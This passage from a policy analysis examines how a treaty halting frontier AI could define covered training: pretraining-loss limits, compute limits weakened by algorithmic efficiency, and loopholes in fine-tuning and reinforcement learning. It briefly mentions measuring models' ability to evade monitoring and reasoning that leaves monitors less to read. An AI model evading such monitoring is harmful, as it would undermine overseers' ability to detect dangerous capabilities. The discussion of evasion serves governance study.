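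Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. It has already begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the company's compute goes. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These measures suit a regime that slows companies down and lets them speed up again as evidence arrives. They would be harder to turn into a prohibition, since someone would have to decide what happens when the measures conflict.

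Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov concludes that capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent of the original speed.

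That might be the right amount for a pacing policy, as Ivanov says, but it isn't a halt. After three years of standby, a model exactly at the limit would score about 21 points higher than one at the limit on the day of signature. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers would then put more effort into both, so his estimate may be too low for the situation a treaty would create.

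### What the treaty text would need

The companies' published losses can't serve as a common scale, because each measured its models on its own code. Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. The technical body would need its own secret test set. The developer could deposit a sealed record of its training data before the run, and inspectors could then test the model on text that people wrote later. Ivanov likewise tested models only on text newer than their training data. The United States and China could each supply half of the text, so that neither knew all of it.

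The test would take little compute. Measuring the loss of a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, two-millionths of a training run of 10^24 FLOP. But the text would pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could keep a copy, so inspectors should use each set of test text only once.

Replacing the text creates another problem, because new text may be easier or harder to predict than the old. A limit of 0.75 would then be stricter in some years than in others. As with benchmarks, drafters could avoid this by naming a reference model instead of a number. A model with openly published weights would be a good choice, because every party could keep its own copy.

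The subject of the text matters less than critics feared. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's code-based figures might make recent models look better than they are, because developers have trained them more heavily on code. Ivanov calculated losses on three mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material. The mixtures agreed closely and gave nearly the same main result. Individual datasets agreed less consistently, so the test should draw on many. Even a broad collection of text would miss a specialised model trained on genetic sequences.

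A dividing line based on pretraining loss needs a separate rule for tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that equally able models can have very different losses because they use different tokenizers. For example, if one model's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, and the model predicts them with an average loss of 1.00, its total loss is 250. If another model's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 200 longer tokens, with an average loss of 1.25, the total is also 250. The models predicted the passage equally well, and dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both the same loss of 0.25 per byte. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have done so when it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens were longer,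 the later losses would look too high, and some of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artefact of the change.

Preventing developers from training on the test text matters less under a ban than in a competition, because memorising the text lowers the loss and brings the developer closer to the prohibited level. As with benchmarks, the developer benefits if the model scores badly on the test without becoming less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a highly capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, so its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter.

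A subtler method is to make the model less confident. If it gives the right word a probability of 90 per cent and a wrong one 10 per cent, the developer can change these to 75 and 25. The loss on that word rises from 0.11 to 0.29, but the model still ranks the right word first, and the developer can quickly reverse the change. Inspectors would therefore need the right to rescale the model's confidence, and perhaps to fine-tune it briefly on ordinary text, before recording the lowest loss they can get. Developers might also mix reinforcement learning into pretraining so that no purely pretrained model exists. The text should require developers to keep checkpoints that inspectors can test, and forbid methods that leave none.

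A limit on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning, even if loss could be measured perfectly. The agreement could limit reinforcement learning compute separately, as MIRI's draft does for all post-training, and count the attempts the model generates toward that limit. Or it could prohibit reinforcement learning on any model below a chosen loss; a threshold of 0.90 would have allowed o3. Inspectors can't see a model's loss from outside the building, so they would still have to find the training by tracking chips, as they would under a FLOP limit.

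### The break that appears only in loss

Loss and capability have also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. It began to fall steeply in February 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a break then.

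Part of the confusion comes from combining companies' scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous blogger, separates Epoch's scores by developer and finds that the rate of improvement doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both changes reflect large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. That would account for the breaks in the index, but not for the lack of one in 2026.

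Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing additional output tokens before they answer. Improvements in this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between this ability and pretraining has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indexes let a model use output tokens flexibly. Steady progress on an index could therefore hide a change in where the progress comes from. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a note that has had less review than its research reports.

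Suppose one model needs 50,000 tokens of written reasoning to plan a cyberattack, and a better pretrained model needs only 2,000. A benchmark with no limit on reasoning length could give them equal scores, even though the second model would be faster and cheaper to run and would leave a monitor far less to read. If METR's explanation is right, pretraining loss gives warning of this danger when a capability index doesn't. Loss gives much less warning of a model like o3, whose extra ability came from reasoning at length.

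Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving all of OpenAI's models the same small allowance of output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores should accelerate in 2026 as loss did. If scores didn't accelerate, Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact would become more plausible, especially since OpenAI admits its test set is small. Anthropic's curve is some evidence against Ord's suspicion. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was almost flat.

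## How gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken a fixed compute limit

A fixed limit on training compute loosens every year, because better methods and data let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a given level of capability requires. Suppose that requirement falls by a factor of g each year. A run of T FLOP carried out t years after signature then achieves what T × g^t FLOP would have achieved at signature. Researchers call this larger number the run's *effective compute*. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, the technical body would have to lower the limit at the same rate:

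limit needed after t years = T / g^t

The table applies both formulas to a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time, log 100 / log g, at which g^t reaches 100.

| Yearly gain (g) | Effective compute of a 10^24 run after 3 years | Limit needed after 3 years | Time until the limit needed is 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10^27 | 10^21 | 2 years |
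| 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

MIRI's draft doesn't require developers to report training below 10^22 FLOP. Once algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed to train a given model a hundredfold, a model that would have taken 10^24 FLOP when the agreement was signed could be trained by anyone without telling the authorities. A single H100 at full speed performs 10^22 operations in about four months. Barnett points out that efficiency gains cause two separate problems. They bring dangerous models within the legal limit, which governments can fix by lowering the limit. They also make it possible to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, where a lower limit would be hard to enforce. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, he thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

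The last column also shows how long a safety margin lasts. If training any dangerous model would take at least a hundred times the permitted compute when the agreement is signed, that margin is gone after 4.2, 2 or 1.1 years, depending on how fast efficiency improves. Setting the initial limit ten times lower extends the margin by 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates and by less than seven months at the fastest. Negotiators choosing between 10^24 and 10^25 therefore need a rough estimate of g.

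### What the historical estimates measure

The usual starting point is a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) summarise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho's team studied hundreds of past language models and separated the improvement due to larger training runs from that due to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

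Larger training runs and better methods arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the 2024 analysis had credited methods with some of the improvement that came from scale, and that correcting for this might reduce the total gain attributed to methods by about a factor of ten. The yearly gain would then be about 2.0-fold. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

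In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency again, this time using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones, but they considered the results broadly consistent. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

Barnett's range of 3 to 60 draws on the 2024 analysis and on later work by Scher (2025) and Ho (2026). At those annual rates, a limit would loosen between 27-fold and 216,000-fold over three years of standby. The estimates differ partly because some measure how much the leading company's methods improve in a year, while others measure how much less compute a follower needs to match a model that already exists. The second rate may be much faster because a follower can copy published methods and train on text written by stronger models. It is also the rate that matters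 for a treaty, since a limit has failed once anybody can build a dangerous model with less compute than it allows.

Retraining old models provides a more concrete check. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, on the cost of reproducing GPT-2, a model from 2019. OpenAI's original training run took 32 of Google's chips a week and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model in three hours for $73 that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that saving came from better and cheaper chips, so algorithmic efficiency improved by less than 2.5-fold a year.

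A contest among hobbyists shows how much an estimate of algorithmic progress can depend on its starting point. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes attempts to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s. Training time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, then barely changed until July before dropping to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The gain was fifteenfold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the next nine months. The first entrants were removing inefficiencies that nobody had tried hard to remove before. The contest also measures time instead of FLOP, so software that keeps the chips busier counts as progress even if the number of operations stays the same.

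### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They used a small Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that current language models are based on. They tested five kinds of improvement, including better ways of representing each word's position in a sentence and better procedures for adjusting the weights. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

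The gains also overlapped. If they had simply multiplied, a model with all the changes would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the older design used for comparison, but the measured figure was 7.9. For improvements that were hard to test this way, the researchers relied on published estimates. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs such as DeepSeek-V3's, which use only part of the model for each token; 1.68 for better tokenizers; and at most 3 for better data. The combined gain was less than 100-fold, which left a factor of at least 220 to explain.

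The researchers explain this by arguing that the most important inventions save more compute in larger runs. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5. When they extended these curves to the compute levels of 2017, the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

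A second invention, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, followed the same pattern. A rule published in 2020 favoured larger models, but research in 2022 showed that data should grow as fast as model size. Following the newer rule made little difference in small runs but increased efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of compute. Together, the two inventions give a gain of about 1,300-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two inventions make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

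The evidence for the 3,360-fold figure is weak for the largest models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023, so the figure depends on trends continuing far beyond the tested sizes. It also assumes that developers followed the two rules for dividing compute, which the researchers say is unclear for many models. Even so, the experiments make it doubtful that one number can describe efficiency gains at every scale.

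The choice of baseline also affects g. Suppose that nobody invents anything after the Transformer, and developers train it with more compute each year. Efficiency would keep rising if measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with scale, but it wouldn't change if measured against the Transformer itself. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may have come from using old ones at larger scale.

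### Whether a low limit lasts longer

A treaty limit fixes the amount of compute a training run can use. If much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency came from making runs larger, models trained at the limit should improve more slowly than the historical estimates suggest, and a low limit should stay effective for longer than a high one.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm can save more compute at larger scales. The mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by only about 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Discovering it would hardly weaken a limit of 10^20 FLOP, but under a limit of 10^25, developers could train models that previously needed 4 × 10^25.

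Davidson also explains how to measure the gain when compute is fixed. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better methods the second time. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain appears to be about 3.3. But the new methods benefited from a larger run. The company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed scale is 2.5.

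Davidson thinks the correction is usually small, because he guesses that companies compare each new method with a recent one. This is compatible with the large effect that Gundlach and colleagues found, because their comparison covers a period in which training compute grew about ten-million-fold, while his covers a single year. For a standby period of a few years, the correction should be closer to Davidson's. To illustrate with his invented figures, a limit would loosen about 16-fold in three years, instead of the 27-fold or more that the uncorrected measurement implies.

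MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is less protected from efficiency gains than its low number suggests. By the usual formula, a run of that size uses about three times as much compute as the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020, so the Transformer already has most of its advantage at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the changes made to Transformers after 2017 gave the same gain at every size they tried. If future progress consists mostly of changes like those, it will weaken limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP at the same rate.

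Better data may weaken a low limit faster than better training methods do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training method and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute and better methods a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues had attributed at most a 3-fold gain to data.

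Researchers built the newer data sets by taking text from the whole web and training filters to select the documents that help models most. Patel and Han suspect that such filtering helps small models more than large ones, since a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. They caution that their scores are noisy because they had to compare models on ten fairly easy tests. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, since each model had learned from different text. They also think that the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large runs possible.

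| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 analysis of language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| The same with Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200 | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | 2012–2023 | under 100 | under 1.5 |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | about 44 | 1.9 |

The small-scale figures are somewhat lower than the others, as the scale argument predicts, but they are too few and too different in method to settle the question. Companies could settle it with a measurement Davidson proposes. Each year they would train models at 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP with their current methods, and compare each with what the previous year's methods achieved with the same compute. If the gain at 10^22 was as large as the gain at 10^26, the claim that low limits last longer would be wrong. Davidson wants companies to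 publish such data to help judge how far AI could speed up its own development. For a treaty, the most useful measurement would be the one at the limit itself, because that gain is the g in the formula.

### The acceleration of 2026

Historical averages are useful only if progress continues at about the same pace, and OpenAI's published losses suggest that it hasn't. Cotra and Denain estimate that pretraining loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. Ordinary growth in compute would not produce this speedup. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, so steady growth should make the loss fall gradually more slowly.

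Effective compute must therefore have risen unusually fast, through larger runs, better methods or both. Calculating g from the fall in loss would require each model's training compute, which leading companies seldom publish. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development. This opinion isn't a measurement, but it is a good reason to doubt that a fixed FLOP limit would have worked well in 2026. The trend after February also covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models in the data.

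The blogger gw offers a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), noting that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the next big advance, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. This timing is consistent with OpenAI having solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used chips it had already bought for a few progressively larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

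If this explanation is right, the average rate over the whole period is the best guide to the future. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 in roughly four years, or 0.06 a year, which is less than half the recent rate. The pace should also drop again once the backlog is used up. But a backlog at OpenAI could not explain why Anthropic's loss also appears to have begun falling faster, though that change is less clear.

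Either way, a treaty would have been less effective. If negotiators had signed a compute limit in January 2026 after checking OpenAI's progress over the previous three years, they would have seen pretraining improve very slowly and might have concluded that their margin would last until the end of the decade. If gw is right, OpenAI already had the ideas that would use up much of that margin, but its engineers had not yet made them work together. Outsiders can't estimate g reliably from released models when developers have improvements they haven't used yet.

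### Restricting research

Supporters of a halt can reply that an agreement can reduce g by restricting research, since g depends on how many people work on better methods and how freely they can experiment. MIRI's draft includes such restrictions, and Barnett thinks they could focus on work that improves general capabilities or distributed training. Without them, a compute limit might even encourage research that weakens it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's warning that laboratories held to a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Developers under a FLOP limit could do the same, and they would have an obvious motive, since more efficient methods would be their only legal way to get a better pretrained model.

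Barnett describes how governments might enforce such restrictions by tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government that recruited the best of them into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes. Even a state without such a programme would find it hard to convince its rivals that it had none.

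Slower growth in compute should also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains appear only in large runs, a ban on those runs removes part of the benefit of new methods and makes it harder to discover which methods provide it. Progress could therefore slow even if some researchers ignored the restrictions.

The research restrictions do not slow progress during standby. If efficiency improves threefold a year for three years of standby, the limit loosens 27-fold before the halt begins. If the restrictions then cut the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, the limit would take about another 18 years to loosen 27-fold again.

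Governments also can't undo the loss by activating the restrictions later, because they can't make people forget a method. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but considers political problems such as the influence of AI companies reversible. Restrictions that began at signature would work better, but they would require states to accept a substantial part of the halt before deciding to have one. They would also interfere with the research that makes ordinary AI products cheaper. A government that wanted only to keep the option of a halt would probably refuse.

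A reporting duty during standby would be easier to accept. Companies could confidentially give the technical body their efficiency measurements at fixed scales, including those for methods not yet used in a released model. Research would continue, but negotiators would know how much the limit had loosened, and a formula that lowers the limit automatically could use these measurements.

### AI researchers and new paradigms

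All of these estimates assume that people do most of the research. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts speeding up AI research. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

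The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development is mixed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic but found no decisive proof. nostalgebraist is suspicious of this explanation because OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to have caused it. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI's own data show that researchers' use of AI coding tools rose about 900 per cent after July 2026 and lines of code per person rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Better methods usually come from experiments, so the extra code may have improved efficiency much less than its volume suggests.

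If AI does take over the research, g may not stay constant. Davidson describes a common way to model this, with a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double once is r. Once AI does the research, better efficiency adds to those inputs, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. In the models Davidson describes, progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, even with a fixed stock of chips. The measured r is too high because it includes gains that depend on larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out, but he thinks this changes the answer only slightly. A treaty that assumed a constant g would fail quickly if r were above 1 but would be adequate if r were below 1.

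AI systems that can do research would also weaken the restrictions on research. Barnett observes that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective, because inspectors couldn't rely on interviewing a few hundred experts if a model were doing the work. Some of that work needs very little compute. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that past improvements in data look like the kind that automated researchers could find by simple trial and error. Patel and Han's own runs each used at most 10^19 FLOP, which takes an H100 about three hours at full speed. Sixteen H100s, about the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could complete roughly 25,000 such runs a year at half speed. The technical body might treat all these runs as one prohibited search, but it would have to find out about them first.

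A completely new way of building AI would be even harder to plan for. Barnett thinks a dramatically more efficient one could make compute limits obsolete, though he considers this more speculative than ordinary progress. He places reasoning models, which become more capable when they run for longer, between ordinary progress and a completely new approach. Running a permitted model for long enough might make it dangerous. Governments could monitor this if it required large sites that they already watched, but not if a small cluster was enough.

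The Transformer gives some idea of how large an efficiency gain to plan for. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, enough by itself to use up a hundredfold safety margin. In their smallest comparison, the gain was only 7.9-fold. A technical body that tested a new method only in small runs could similarly underestimate its advantage at larger scales, so it should test at several sizes and check whether the advantage grows. During standby, it could ask companies to run these tests at full scale, but after activation the halt would prohibit the largest ones.

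## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to existing models

Lowering the limit on new training runs does not affect models that companies have already trained. Developers have published the weights of many models that exceed MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

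Changes to existing models are the hardest case for a definition of covered training. The pretraining is already done, so a developer can make the model more capable with a small fraction of the original compute. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless now. By that standard, whether an existing model can safely stay in use depends on how much further training the agreement allows.

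### Three ways to count later training

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An agreement could limit its further training by capping the new compute alone, the total of original and new compute, or the new compute as a share of the original.

MIRI's draft counts the new compute alone. Its limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is 2 per cent of gpt-oss-120B's original run.

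The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to cumulative training compute. If a halt counted compute the same way with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, gpt-oss-120B's original training would already be five times the limit, so even an hour of fine-tuning to make it refuse criminal requests would be unlawful.

The European Commission gives a company that modifies somebody else's model a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, one-third is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, some 17 times MIRI's limit. The Commission wanted a high threshold so that most fine-tuning would create no duties, and did not intend it as a limit on training. The table shows how much new training each rule would permit if a halt adopted it.

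| Original run (FLOP) | New compute alone, limit 10^23 | Sum, limit 10^24 | One-third of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 5 × 10^24 (gpt-oss-120B) | 10^23 | none | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^23 | none | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the usual formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, but enough to train a model with ten times as many active parameters on only 45 billion. A relative threshold treats developers of small and large models alike, but in a halt it would allow the most new training for the models closest to being dangerous. The owner of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could use 170 times as much compute to modify it as MIRI would allow for training an entirely new model.

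Unlike MIRI's rule, a limit set as a share of the original model's training compute also requires knowing that compute, which companies seldom publish. If a modifier can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines substitute one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models classed as posing systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Since gpt-oss-120B is below the systemic-risk threshold, a modifier who didn't know its compute would probably face a limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit for a modifier who knew it.

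Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a lower share, counting fine-tuning towards a regulatory threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original model's training compute, or 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B. They reason that a model's loss has to fall by about 2 per cent before the improvement is statistically clear. If loss is proportional to compute^−0.15, a 2 per cent fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent. They didn't want to count all fine-tuning, because one public website already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

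This derivation suits ordinary continued pretraining but is of little use for reinforcement learning, which made OpenAI's o3 much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. For models that exist when the halt is activated, a fixed limit on new compute is the safest of these rules, provided that successive runs count towards it together. For models started later, a limit on the sum of pretraining and post-training compute is better. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could pretrain a new model with 10^24 FLOP and then post-train it with another 10^23.

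### Runs in succession

MIRI's draft has no clause that adds successive runs together. A developer could post-train gpt-oss-120B with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, save the weights and start another run from them. After twelve such runs, the total added compute would exceed the limit for a new model. American and Chinese inspectors could stop this by refusing approval, which every run above 10^22 FLOP requires.

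A laboratory needs no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, an amount 16 H100s can perform in about a week. It could therefore complete fifty runs a year just below that size, each starting from the previous run's weights, and add about 5 × 10^23 FLOP without reporting anything. An inspector might argue that the fifty runs were one "computational process", but the draft doesn't settle the point.

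Reinforcement learning would take longer, because chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. At the reinforcement learning rates, the same 16 H100s would take one to four years to perform 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit format.

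MIRI's draft, read literally, also allows several developers to share the work. One team could add 9 × 10^22 FLOP of training to a model and publish the result for a team in another country to continue, or ten teams could train separate copies and average the weights.

The European rules require the original developer to keep counting training compute throughout the model's life. Anyone who starts from existing weights must include the compute that trained them when checking a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But the one-third test refers to "the modification" and doesn't specify how to treat a series of them. If each developer compared only its own compute with the total for the model it received, and stayed just below one-third, the total would grow by a factor of nearly 4/3 at each step and about tenfold after eight steps. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one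 instance or in the aggregate", and a treaty should add "by any developer".

Such a clause could attach the running total of compute to the weights instead of the company. The technical body would register each large model's weights at activation. Developers would then name the starting weights for every declared run, and anyone who merged models would add the models' totals together. Hidden runs would still be a problem, because comparing two sets of weights shows that somebody changed the model but not how much compute the change took.

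### How much post-training adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many kinds of improvement by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the score of a model with it, divided by the compute actually used. Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to gpt-oss-120B.

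| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of original compute | Same share of 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | 5 × 10^21 |
| Training a verifier to choose the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | 1.25 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 5 × 10^23 |

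Under MIRI's draft, a developer could make either of the first two improvements without reporting it, but the other two would exceed the limit. The gains apply only to the tests used. Training a model to follow instructions improved its performance on that task more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not help on many others. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models they studied are now very old.

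Companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the gains in OpenAI's models came from post-training.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how such gains grow with compute:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

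The model's pass rate starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A, as reinforcement learning compute, C, increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 1. If C_mid is 10^22 FLOP, a model trained up to MIRI's limit of 10^23 would reach 56 per cent, so the limit would prevent very little of the gain. If C_mid is 10^24, the model would reach only 24 per cent. Developers can fit the curve to small runs and extrapolate, but, as with pretraining, the method that does better in small runs may not be better at large scale.

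The same amount of reinforcement learning also achieves more on a better starting model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones generally learned more from the same compute. The gains from size levelled off, and the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the largest. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. An allowance of 10^23 FLOP will therefore achieve more if developers improve their pretraining during standby, even if post-training methods stay the same.

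*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also compared 400 ways of dividing a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. If 28 per cent were also best for a model pretrained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its developer would want about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The one-third rule would allow 86 per cent of that amount, and MIRI's limit would allow about 5 per cent. This is a long extrapolation from very small models, but it suggests that a one-third limit would hardly restrain a developer.

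Some developers have used far more than one-third of the original model's compute to modify it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. About a quarter of the total compute went into the base model, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. Cursor's share rose to 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). When the European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to exceed one-third, but within nine months Cursor had used about nine times that amount for Composer 2.

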